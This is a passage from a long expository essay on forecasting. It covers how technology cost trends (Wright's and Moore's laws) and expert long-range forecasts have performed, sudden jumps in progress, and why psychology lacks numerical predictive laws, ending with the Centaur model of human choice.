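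The reason is that total production usually grows at a steady rate. If the logarithm of total production rises by r a year, and y changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then y changes by ωr a year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar modules r was 0.318 and ω was −0.38, and their product, −0.121, equals the drift the researchers measured directly. Total production is also very smooth, because one unusual year barely changes a sum over all past years. The data are therefore seldom enough to distinguish the two laws.

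A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know why their cost falls. If production lowers the cost, a subsidy makes later panels cheaper for everyone. If the cost falls with time however many panels people buy, the government would do better to wait.

One proposed explanation is that production itself lowers costs. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that people learn by doing, because workers and engineers who make a product find faults and cheaper methods that they would not have found otherwise. This explains why costs fall, but not by itself why they fall by the same percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. The cause could also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers and so increases production. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causal link is not.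 They also cite research on technologies that improved substantially before anyone had produced much.

An ω of −0.38 means that the price of solar modules falls by 23% with each doubling. The industry survey that PV Tech describes now gives 26% for 1976 to 2025, up from 24.9% two editions earlier, probably partly because of sales below cost. World solar capacity grew roughly twentyfold between 2013 and 2025, or a little over four doublings. At 23% per doubling, the price should have fallen about threefold, so Wright's law would have missed the twelvefold fall by about as much as Moore's law did.

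### What a trend leaves out

These methods work only for a product that already exists and has a price record. There were no prices for fission energy in 1933 or for satellite television channels in 1945, so trend extrapolation could not have predicted either invention. Popper's argument does little to weaken cost forecasts, which assume only that engineers will keep making discoveries at about the usual rate.

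The product also needs a unit whose meaning stays the same over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly ideal, although generating it more cleanly and safely has added to its cost. A television set is a poor unit because sets have improved so much that their falling price understates the progress. Choosing a unit is even harder for AI, where researchers extrapolate measures such as scaling laws and time horizons.

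A forecaster can learn very little from a cost trend about how widely people will use a technology. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, though they had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of all energy. It spread much more slowly than its growth trend had suggested, even though modules became cheap sooner than the cost trend implied. But an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which modules supplied 16% of electricity by 2050, now looks too slow.

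The data are even less useful for predicting how people will use a product once it is cheap. Transistor prices were among the fastest to fall in the collection, but nobody could have learned from this that people would one day carry cameras and maps in their telephones.

### Sudden jumps

Someone extending a trend assumes that the coming years will be broadly like the past ones. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where this assumption failed badly, and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the group examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, and another five that each brought between ten and a hundred years' worth.

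The speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic has jumped ahead of its past trend several times. According to AI Impacts (2015), the steamship *Oregon* managed 18.6 knots in 1884, ten years ahead of the trend. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across at 106 knots, 351 years ahead. In 1957 the Soviet R-7 missile could have made the crossing at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead. A forecaster who knew only the speeds of earlier craft could not have expected the aeroplane or the missile.

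Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look largest where progress had been slow. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, so a sudden tenfold drop would equal 115 years of progress. The same drop in the price of transistors would equal less than five years, too little to count as a jump. The results also depend on how the researchers draw the earlier trend. They found eight jumps of more than ten years in the record for the longest bridge span, but only five remained when they changed the method slightly.

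These figures do not show how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* later counted 20 of 38 trends with at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 with one of at least a century. But the group had started with cases that people suggested because they suspected a jump. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big jump. The post guesses that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rough estimate of 4 in 50, or 8%, and it adds that even this may be too high.

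Smaller jumps are much more common. AIwire (2013) reports on a model called Step and Wait, whose developers tested it in six markets and found that most technologies went through periods of no progress separated by sudden improvements. This pattern is a bigger problem for smooth-curve forecasts than for a random walk, whose shocks already allow for uneven years. Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme shocks were more common than their model assumed. However, their records each followed a product that was already on sale, whereas the largest jumps in the Atlantic record came from new kinds of machine.

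## How long-range technology forecasts by people have scored

New kinds of device have no cost record to extrapolate, so forecasts of them have mostly relied on the judgment of people who know the field. Several researchers have graded forecasts of this sort made ten or more years ahead.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the eight judges, from industry and universities, independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or a 2 meant that the forecast had come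 true, a 3 that it might still do so, and a 4 or a 5 that it was wrong. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80% in computers and communication, and no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included health, transport, materials and aerospace. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst marks to the two forecasts of human hibernation (one for hours or days, the other for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

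All hundred forecasts had the same deadline, 2000, so a device that arrived in 1975 counted as much as one that arrived in 1999. The judges therefore tested what would exist by then, and learned almost nothing about whether Kahn and Wiener could predict when each device would arrive.

The pass mark was fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, it averaged 2.4 and failed, although most of the panel thought it had come true. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close, so a more generous grader could have reported 74%.

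Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each innovation. They did write that a responsible person could argue that each one had "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the main hundred a higher probability.

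If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have scored a much better 0.25. Even if "a great likelihood" meant only 75%, they would have scored 0.34. However, the book also says it was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may not have accepted these probabilities.

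### Military technology for 2020

The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A technology counted as available if any country had built and tested a complete system, if someone was selling it, or if armed forces were using it, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

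As with Albright's panel, a forecast counted as a hit if the predicted device arrived at any time by the deadline. The researchers published their results two years before the deadline, so the graders had to judge some technologies still in development.

Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague to grade and reworded others. If a source said a technology might be available provided that certain research succeeded, they changed this to say that it would be available. A forecast could therefore earn full marks when its source had only called the technology possible, or no marks when the research it depended on had failed. Some of the remaining forecasts were still unclear, such as "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", meaning rotors that swivel so that an aircraft can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Six graders gave this forecast half marks and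 a seventh gave it none. The V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor transport, had first flown in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared.

Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance, but part of it comes from how the researchers pooled the sources. The lowest-scoring category, weapons aimed at visible targets, averaged 0.50. Four of its nine statements formed two contradictory pairs. Two sources expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another said there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. The sources also contradicted each other about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the category could have scored at most about 0.78.

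Kott and Perconti also point out that they didn't count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of the sources had predicted. An army would want to know about these misses at least as much as about the false alarms.

### Whether and when

Researchers who grade forecast dates have to choose how large an error to allow. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, allowed 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1970 for 1990 would count as correct if the event happened between 1984 and 1996. Her team at Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team wrote standard definitions for vague terms and searched public sources for what had happened. They could check 435 of the forecasts, of which 128 concerned technology.

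The technology forecasts had a hit rate of 37%. The team also checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, not limited to technology, and 12 were hits. That rate is close to Albright's 45%, but the two studies defined a hit differently. Mullins's rule counts a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 as a hit if the technology arrived between about 1990 and 2010. Albright's test would count a device that arrived in 1980 but not one that arrived in 2005.

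Her data also give a rough idea of how much harder it is to predict when something will happen than whether it will. She removed 12 forecasts with extremely large errors. Of the events predicted in the remaining 423, about 56% had happened at some time, but only 36% had happened within the permitted dates. Most of these forecasts were about subjects other than technology, such as population and the economy. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to an earlier collection made up entirely of technology forecasts. They concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. According to Kott and Perconti, the hit rate in that study was 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones.

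Mullins found no such decline. The hit rate for the forecasts she scored was about a third at ten years and slightly higher beyond twenty. But the 30% rule allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one, so errors in years could triple without lowering the hit rate.

She also reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but she could calculate an error only for events that had happened. Her average therefore leaves out some forecasts that were far too optimistic, such as predictions that something would arrive by 1990 when it still hasn't.

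Japan has the longest series of expert forecasts. Its government has run surveys since 1971 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Expert panels judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine.

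Most of the topics in that 70% had come true only partly. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, breaks down the results about 20 years after each survey in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Of the topics in the 1971 survey, 28% had come true fully and 36% partly. For the survey of the early 1990s, the figures were 10% and 58%. The institute's newer *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, mostly from two later surveys in the 1990s, and again finds that about 70% had come true fully or partly.

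Yokoo gives examples of forecast dates that were too late and others that were too early. In a survey held just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. The date forecast for a method to stop cancer from spreading has moved later with every survey.

### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser reviewed the literature on long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on them. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much of value from the record. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, a group of experts predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could be true of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands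 of users or billions.

Precise forecasts can be misgraded too. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, gives an example in its notes on the data. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas NASA would be using for deep-space communication in 1985, but they had been in place since 1972, so under the 30% rule the forecast counted as a miss by 13 years. The collection also included a correct forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, although this doesn't predict when something will happen.

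Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A hit rate also means little without a baseline, such as the score of someone who guesses or who assumes that nothing will change. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 predictions about mental health care, made in 1981, of which 13 proved correct after 30 years. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the experts probably weren't just guessing. Nobody can do this calculation for most collections of forecasts, because the forecasters also chose which inventions to list, and a coin toss can't simulate that choice.

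To get a baseline, Mullins picked dates at random and estimated that a guesser would be right 21% of the time. Forecasts made by asking experts were right 17% of the time. She still concluded that every method beat guessing, since the experts' shortfall was not statistically significant. That is a mistake, because the lack of a significant shortfall doesn't show that the experts did better than a guesser. Muehlhauser did not find the 21% estimate convincing. Nearly all of these expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the low score may reflect that report more than expert judgement in general.

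People also remember forecasts selectively. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right, and that person's answers are the most likely to be quoted decades later. In 2014 newspapers praised predictions Isaac Asimov had made in 1964 as accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted his hits and misses. The studies that grade every usable forecast in a document avoid some of this bias, but someone still has to choose the documents and may favor famous ones such as *The Year 2000*.

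Forecasters who grade themselves tend to do well. In *How accurate are your forecasts*, Hines (2009) reports that he and his colleagues were right about 67% of the time in a 1997 book about life in 2025, though 16 years still remained when he graded it. He also reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions. Most institutions never check their forecasts, according to Muehlhauser, so their forecasters have little reason to be careful. The US Energy Information Administration is an exception, and published its latest comparison of old projections with results, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025*, in February 2026.

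Some studies of shorter-range forecasts are better designed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precise questions about politics and economics. The scores that Muehlhauser quotes imply that these probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. People answering outside their own field did about equally well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, also found that specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people. Fewer than half of the American predictions he studied had come true or were coming true, and predictions of a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions of the technology itself.

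### Why computing did better

Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's both found that forecasts did better in computing than in other fields. In Japan, too, a high share of information technology topics fully came true, while transport and energy did badly.

Whether an idea had an agreed theory behind it doesn't explain the gap. Physicists understood nuclear explosives very well in 1967, and the Soviet Union went on to set off more than a hundred of them for civil purposes, but civil use still received one of the panel's worst marks. The physics of missile defence was also well known. Missile defence was difficult because it was expensive and an enemy could respond by building more missiles or adding decoys. Of the panel's worst-rated ideas, only human hibernation clearly lacked a theory.

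Albright thought the reason was a steady trend. By 1967 computing and communication had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and cheaper equipment let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Mullins's results are consistent with this, since forecasts based on quantitative trends were right 49% of the time. But many of those forecasts were about things that change slowly, like the growth of cities, and neither researcher tested whether forecasts within one field did better when there was already a trend to follow. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay adds that electronics was the only area where extrapolating past progress from 1966 would have predicted too little. Accelerating progress makes a forecast more likely to be scored as correct when the only test is whether something exists by the deadline.

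Cost and demand matter as well. Yokoo reports that cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and space, where a single project can need government support. Kay notes that automated department stores, another 1967 idea, were technically feasible by 1998 but customers didn't want them.

Broad wording may also have helped some forecasts come true. "Pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many ways, with any kind of computer. In 1971 the Japanese experts predicted a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels, and it arrived, though they knew nothing of the internet. Two decades later their successors predicted that by 2004 an international network using ISDN, a particular way of sending data over telephone lines, would reach almost every country. It never did, because a different technology took its place.

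## Why the science of mind has no agreed predictive theory

Psychologists have run experiments since the 1870s and found many reliable regularities, but they have no agreed theory for calculating behaviour in a new situation the way astronomers can calculate a new orbit. If forecasters in 1967 had been able to calculate what people would want, decide or invent, they might not have predicted automated department stores.

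### Units, combination and constants

Newton's law relates masses, distances and times, which physicists everywhere measure in the same units. An IQ score, by contrast, only gives a person's rank. Test publishers adjust the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70.

Physicists also know how to combine causes. Clairaut could add the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn to the pull of the Sun, because forces add up by a simple geometric rule. Psychologists have studied fear, greed and tiredness separately, but they have no rule for predicting what an investor who feels all three will do.

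Finally, physicists can measure a constant once and use it again. They use the same value of GM for the Earth to calculate the Moon's orbit and Clarke's satellite orbit. Psychology has few such constants. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people give a loss 2.25 times as much weight as a gain of the same size. In a later review of about 600 published estimates, the average was near 2, but the estimates varied widely with the people studied and the method used. A forecaster who needs the number for a new group usually has to measure it again.

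### Meehl's paradox

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that better measurement makes tests harder for a physical theory to pass but easier for a typical psychological theory, because the psychological theory does not predict specific numbers.

A physical theory usually predicts a value, and more precise measurement narrows the range of results that agree with it. A typical psychological theory predicts only a direction, such as that one group will score higher than another. Two groups of people are almost never exactly the same on any measure, so a large enough study will find some difference between them. Even a worthless theory then has a 50% chance of predicting the direction correctly.

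Meehl supported this with data that he and David Lykken were analysing, which covered 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, for over 55,000 school leavers in Minnesota. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the 990 possible pairs of variables.

One of his examples was naming colours. He was confident that a big enough study would find a difference between hungry people and people who had just eaten, although no interesting theory connects hunger with colour names. Suppose scores on a colour-naming test have a standard deviation of 15 points, hunger changes the average by 1.5 points, and a worthless theory predicts the direction of the change at random. With 50 people in each group, the theory passes a standard significance test (one that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference) in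 only about 7% of studies. With 5,000 people in each group, the test almost always detects the difference, so the theory passes whenever its prediction has the right direction, which is 50% of the time.

Now suppose a worthless theory must predict the size of the difference, and its prediction is a random number between −10 and +10 points. The prediction passes if the measured difference is within two standard errors of it. With 50 people in each group, two standard errors are 6 points, and the prediction passes nearly 60% of the time. With 5,000 in each group, two standard errors are 0.6 points, and it passes only 6% of the time.

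*Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) makes the same point with an example about weather. Nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that predicted only that some rain would fall in April. If it correctly named the seven days on which rain would fall, people would take it seriously, because there are about 2 million ways to choose seven days out of thirty.

Meehl admitted that his argument is less convincing for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, though he thought it still held. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, replied with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide in advance how close to the prediction a result must be. If the theory about hunger had to predict a difference of at least 3 points, a larger study would be more likely to refute it, since the true difference is 1.5. This fixes the test, but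 researchers need a reason to choose 3 points, and a vague theory doesn't give them one.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Meehl imagined a psychologist who wants to know how social fear affects eyesight. The psychologist uses a questionnaire to pick shy young men and has an attractive, hostile assistant frighten them. If he finds no effect, his theory may be wrong, but the questionnaire may also be a poor measure of shyness, or the assistant may not have been frightening. Physicists also rely on such auxiliary assumptions, but can usually check them more easily. For instance, a particle accelerator works by largely the same physics that they use it to study.

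Meehl thought this was partly why psychological theories tended to fade away without anyone refuting them or building on them. In the 1960s, researchers published 196 papers on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer concluded in 1973 that researchers still didn't know how real groups compare with individuals.

He blamed the subject matter as well as bad method, and listed 20 features that make people hard to study, such as small events with large consequences and the way a person's behaviour changes how others behave towards them. He expected some work, including psychological testing and behaviour genetics, to last.

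### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Meehl hoped that psychologists would eventually make more numerical predictions. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that one kind of law will always be out of their reach. His argument, which Davidson set out in *Mental Events* in 1970, starts from three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. A ship approaches, a sailor comes to believe that it is approaching, and he decides to turn the wheel.
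2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law has no exceptions. If nature is partly random, it gives probabilities that no further information could improve.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The first two principles seem to imply strict laws connecting mind and body, which the third denies. Davidson's solution was that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. The explosion is also the most newsworthy event of the day, so the most newsworthy event caused the collapse, but no law of engineering involves newsworthiness. In the same way, the sailor's decision must have some other description that fits a strict law. Davidson thought only physics could provide such a description, and concluded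 that the decision is also a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism.

Davidson's case for the third principle rests on a comparison with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone whose measurements broke this rule would suspect that a rod had bent or that she had misread the ruler, because lengths make no sense without the rule. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires depend on a similar rule, that people are mostly consistent and reasonable.

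Davidson doubted that a strict law could link brain states to beliefs, because we identify the two by different standards of evidence. If a woman takes an umbrella, her neighbour can infer that she expects rain only if he assumes that she wants to stay dry and isn't returning the umbrella to a friend. If she then leaves it at a friend's house, he will revise his view of what she believed to make sense of everything she did. A neurologist describing her brain has no reason to make it look reasonable. A strict law would have to satisfy both standards in every case, and Davidson saw no reason why they should always agree. He admitted that nothing he could say on this point "deserves to be called a proof".

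Laws that mention only mental events can't be strict either, because events outside the mind can always interfere. For example, a stroke can stop a person from carrying out a plan.

Philosophers have objected to each principle. The first is an assumption, although few people doubt it. The second is harder to defend, because people can know that striking a match caused a flame without knowing any exceptionless law. Davidson could reply that such a law exists in other terms, but according to the encyclopedia, his arguments support only laws with exceptions. On the third, Davidson conceded that all systems of measurement depend on a web of other assumptions, so this dependence alone can't set the mind apart. William Child defended the third principle by pointing to the huge number of circumstances that affect what people do, but a huge number also affect whether a match lights.

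PhilPapers' *Anomalous Monism and Mental Causation* summarises the further objection that if events cause one another only through their physical properties, their mental properties have no effect. This is a problem for Davidson's account of how thoughts cause actions, but it doesn't show that strict psychological laws exist.

Even if Davidson's argument is correct, it restricts forecasting less than it may seem. It covers beliefs, desires and intentions, but not pains and other sensations. Davidson also accepted that rough generalisations about people are often a good guide to new cases, and his argument puts no limit on how accurate they can be.

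### Laws with exceptions

A science can have useful laws even if nobody can restate them in the language of physics, as Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974). His example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. When the United States replaced the silver in its quarters with copper and nickel in 1965, people spent the new coins and kept the old ones. But money can also be shell beads or a signature on a cheque. Physics applies to all of these, but they share no physical property that explains why the law holds.

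Fodor used this variety to explain why such laws have exceptions. Each physical form of money, or of a mental state, works through its own mechanism, and some of those mechanisms will fail in ways that economists or psychologists do not study. He expected the lower-level science to explain the failures. A neurologist, for example, can explain the seizure that prevented a man from keeping a promise he wanted to keep.

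*The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) criticised the claim that this variety stops physics from explaining higher-level laws. Forecasters can mostly ignore that dispute, but they need to know when a law fails. Gresham's law fails if people can refuse the bad money. By 2009, for example, Zimbabweans had abandoned their collapsing currency for American dollars and South African rand. An economist who knows this condition can still use the law.

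### Intelligence

Psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is. In 1921 a journal put the question to leading researchers, and the fourteen who replied gave widely differing answers. By 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected about 70 definitions. They proposed their own, which scores an agent π by how well it achieves goals across all environments μ that a computer could simulate:

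Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count the most. The definition is exact, but nobody can use it to measure a person or a machine, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

In 2019 another AI researcher, François Chollet, instead defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Suppose one chess player needed a million practice games to reach a certain standard and another needed a thousand. Chollet would count the second as more intelligent, even though they now play equally well.

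Psychologists agree more about test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, *g*, which contributes to every score. If tests i and j depend on *g* with strengths λᵢ and λⱼ, and share nothing else, the correlation between them should be

r = λᵢλⱼ.

Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, give a correlation of 0.56. In a typical set of mental tests, *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people.

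*g* also helps predict performance at school and work. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and overall exam performance at 16, so *g* accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in exam performance. Estimates of the correlation with performance at work are lower and more disputed, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

None of this shows that *g* is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many independent abilities could produce the same pattern. If there were 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 60 of them at random, any two tests would share about 36. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 0.6 (36/60) without any general ability. Researchers can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

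*g* also describes differences between people, so it can't explain how any one of them solves a problem. Nor does it explain why performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Publishers had to keep making a score of 100 harder to reach, so the score, unlike a centimetre, is not a fixed standard.

### Consciousness

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, although there were many theories by then. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a looser 2024 count of more than 200.

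According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, Koch's concession was supported by a long "adversarial collaboration", in which advocates of rival theories design a test together. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives the full results.

According to integrated information theory, a network is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not. A quantity called phi measures this. The theory's supporters place human consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central in this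 theory.

Before seeing the results, the two camps and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

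One prediction was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, and about 70% using those from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% by guessing. This fitted both theories. The computer could also identify which way a face was pointing using recordings from the back of the brain, but not using those from the prefrontal cortex. That counted against the workspace theory, since people plainly see which way a face is pointing.

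The theories also made different predictions about timing. Integrated information theory implies that activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the picture is shown. Of 657 electrodes there, 25 showed this pattern, which was enough to support the theory but only about 4% of the total. Workspace theory implies one burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. A later, more flexible analysis found one electrode with both bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicted.

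The last prediction concerned connections between brain areas. Integrated information theory requires areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasts, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Workspace theory requires a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces or objects. The measure everyone had agreed on in advance didn't show this link, but a second measure did.

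Each side could therefore point to some successes, and the neutral researchers did not declare a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results confirmed the importance of the back of the brain, but accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that they can't blame the missing second burst on poor sensitivity, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly to the start of the picture and other areas responded to its end.

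After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims. Ferrante and colleagues agree that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They also agree that supporters could keep the core and change their minds about where in the brain it operates, which is an example of Meehl's problem of auxiliary assumptions.

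The field is far from having a measurable quantity. To calculate phi, for example, a researcher has to compare the whole network with the ways of dividing it up. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide them into two groups. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the number of ways to divide them is far larger.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for similar tests in monkeys and mice.

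### Fitts's law

Some human behaviour follows numerical laws very closely. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts asked people to tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. He found that the time for each movement depends on the distance D between the plates and their width W:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W).

A line fitted to his results for a light stylus gives a = 0.013 seconds and b = 0.095 seconds. If the plates are 16 cm apart and 2 cm wide, the logarithm is 4 and the predicted time is 0.39 seconds. Halving the plates' width adds 0.095 seconds, and so does doubling the distance between them. Doubling both the width and the distance leaves the time unchanged. The correlation between the formula and his measurements was 0.98, and designers still use versions of the formula to decide how large to make buttons on a screen.

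Fitts's law passes Meehl's test because it predicts movement times that more precise timing could refute. Researchers found that it fits less well for very easy movements, and many now use a slightly different formula. But the parameters a and b vary with the person and the device, so designers have to measure them separately for a mouse and a touchscreen.

Fitts's law works partly because Fitts told his participants exactly what to do. Only two variables mattered much, each movement lasted less than a second, and participants got feedback on every tap. The law can't predict which button a person will want to press.

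### Centaur: prediction without an accepted theory

In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a single model meant to predict people's choices across much of psychology. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. Given a description of the experiment and everything a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

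The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose records they had kept out of its training. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's story, added a third option to a two-option game, or used logic problems unlike anything in its extra training.

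Critics accept that Centaur predicts well in these tests but doubt that it works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, when most people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with misleading ones, Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the real instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequences of choices rather than on an understanding of the task.

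Another criticism is that the main test is easier than it sounds. Centaur is given a participant's real choices up to the one it has to predict, so its errors can't build up. When other researchers had it generate every choice in an experiment, its behaviour differed from people's in several tasks. Predicting what someone will do over the next year is hard for the same reason, because the person's later choices will depend on earlier ones that the forecaster also has to predict.

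Predicting an action is also different from explaining it. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to a friend all at once. Davidson argued that the explanation is whichever reason caused the movement. A model could predict the movement perfectly without identifying that reason.

The same difference exists in astronomy. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses more than 2,000 years ago from a cycle of about 18 years, without a theory of gravity. Their method worked because the Moon kept repeating the same pattern, but nobody could have used it to plan a spacecraft's route to Neptune. Centaur has gone somewhat further by predicting choices in altered tasks, but all its tests were psychology experiments with clear instructions and a short list of options.

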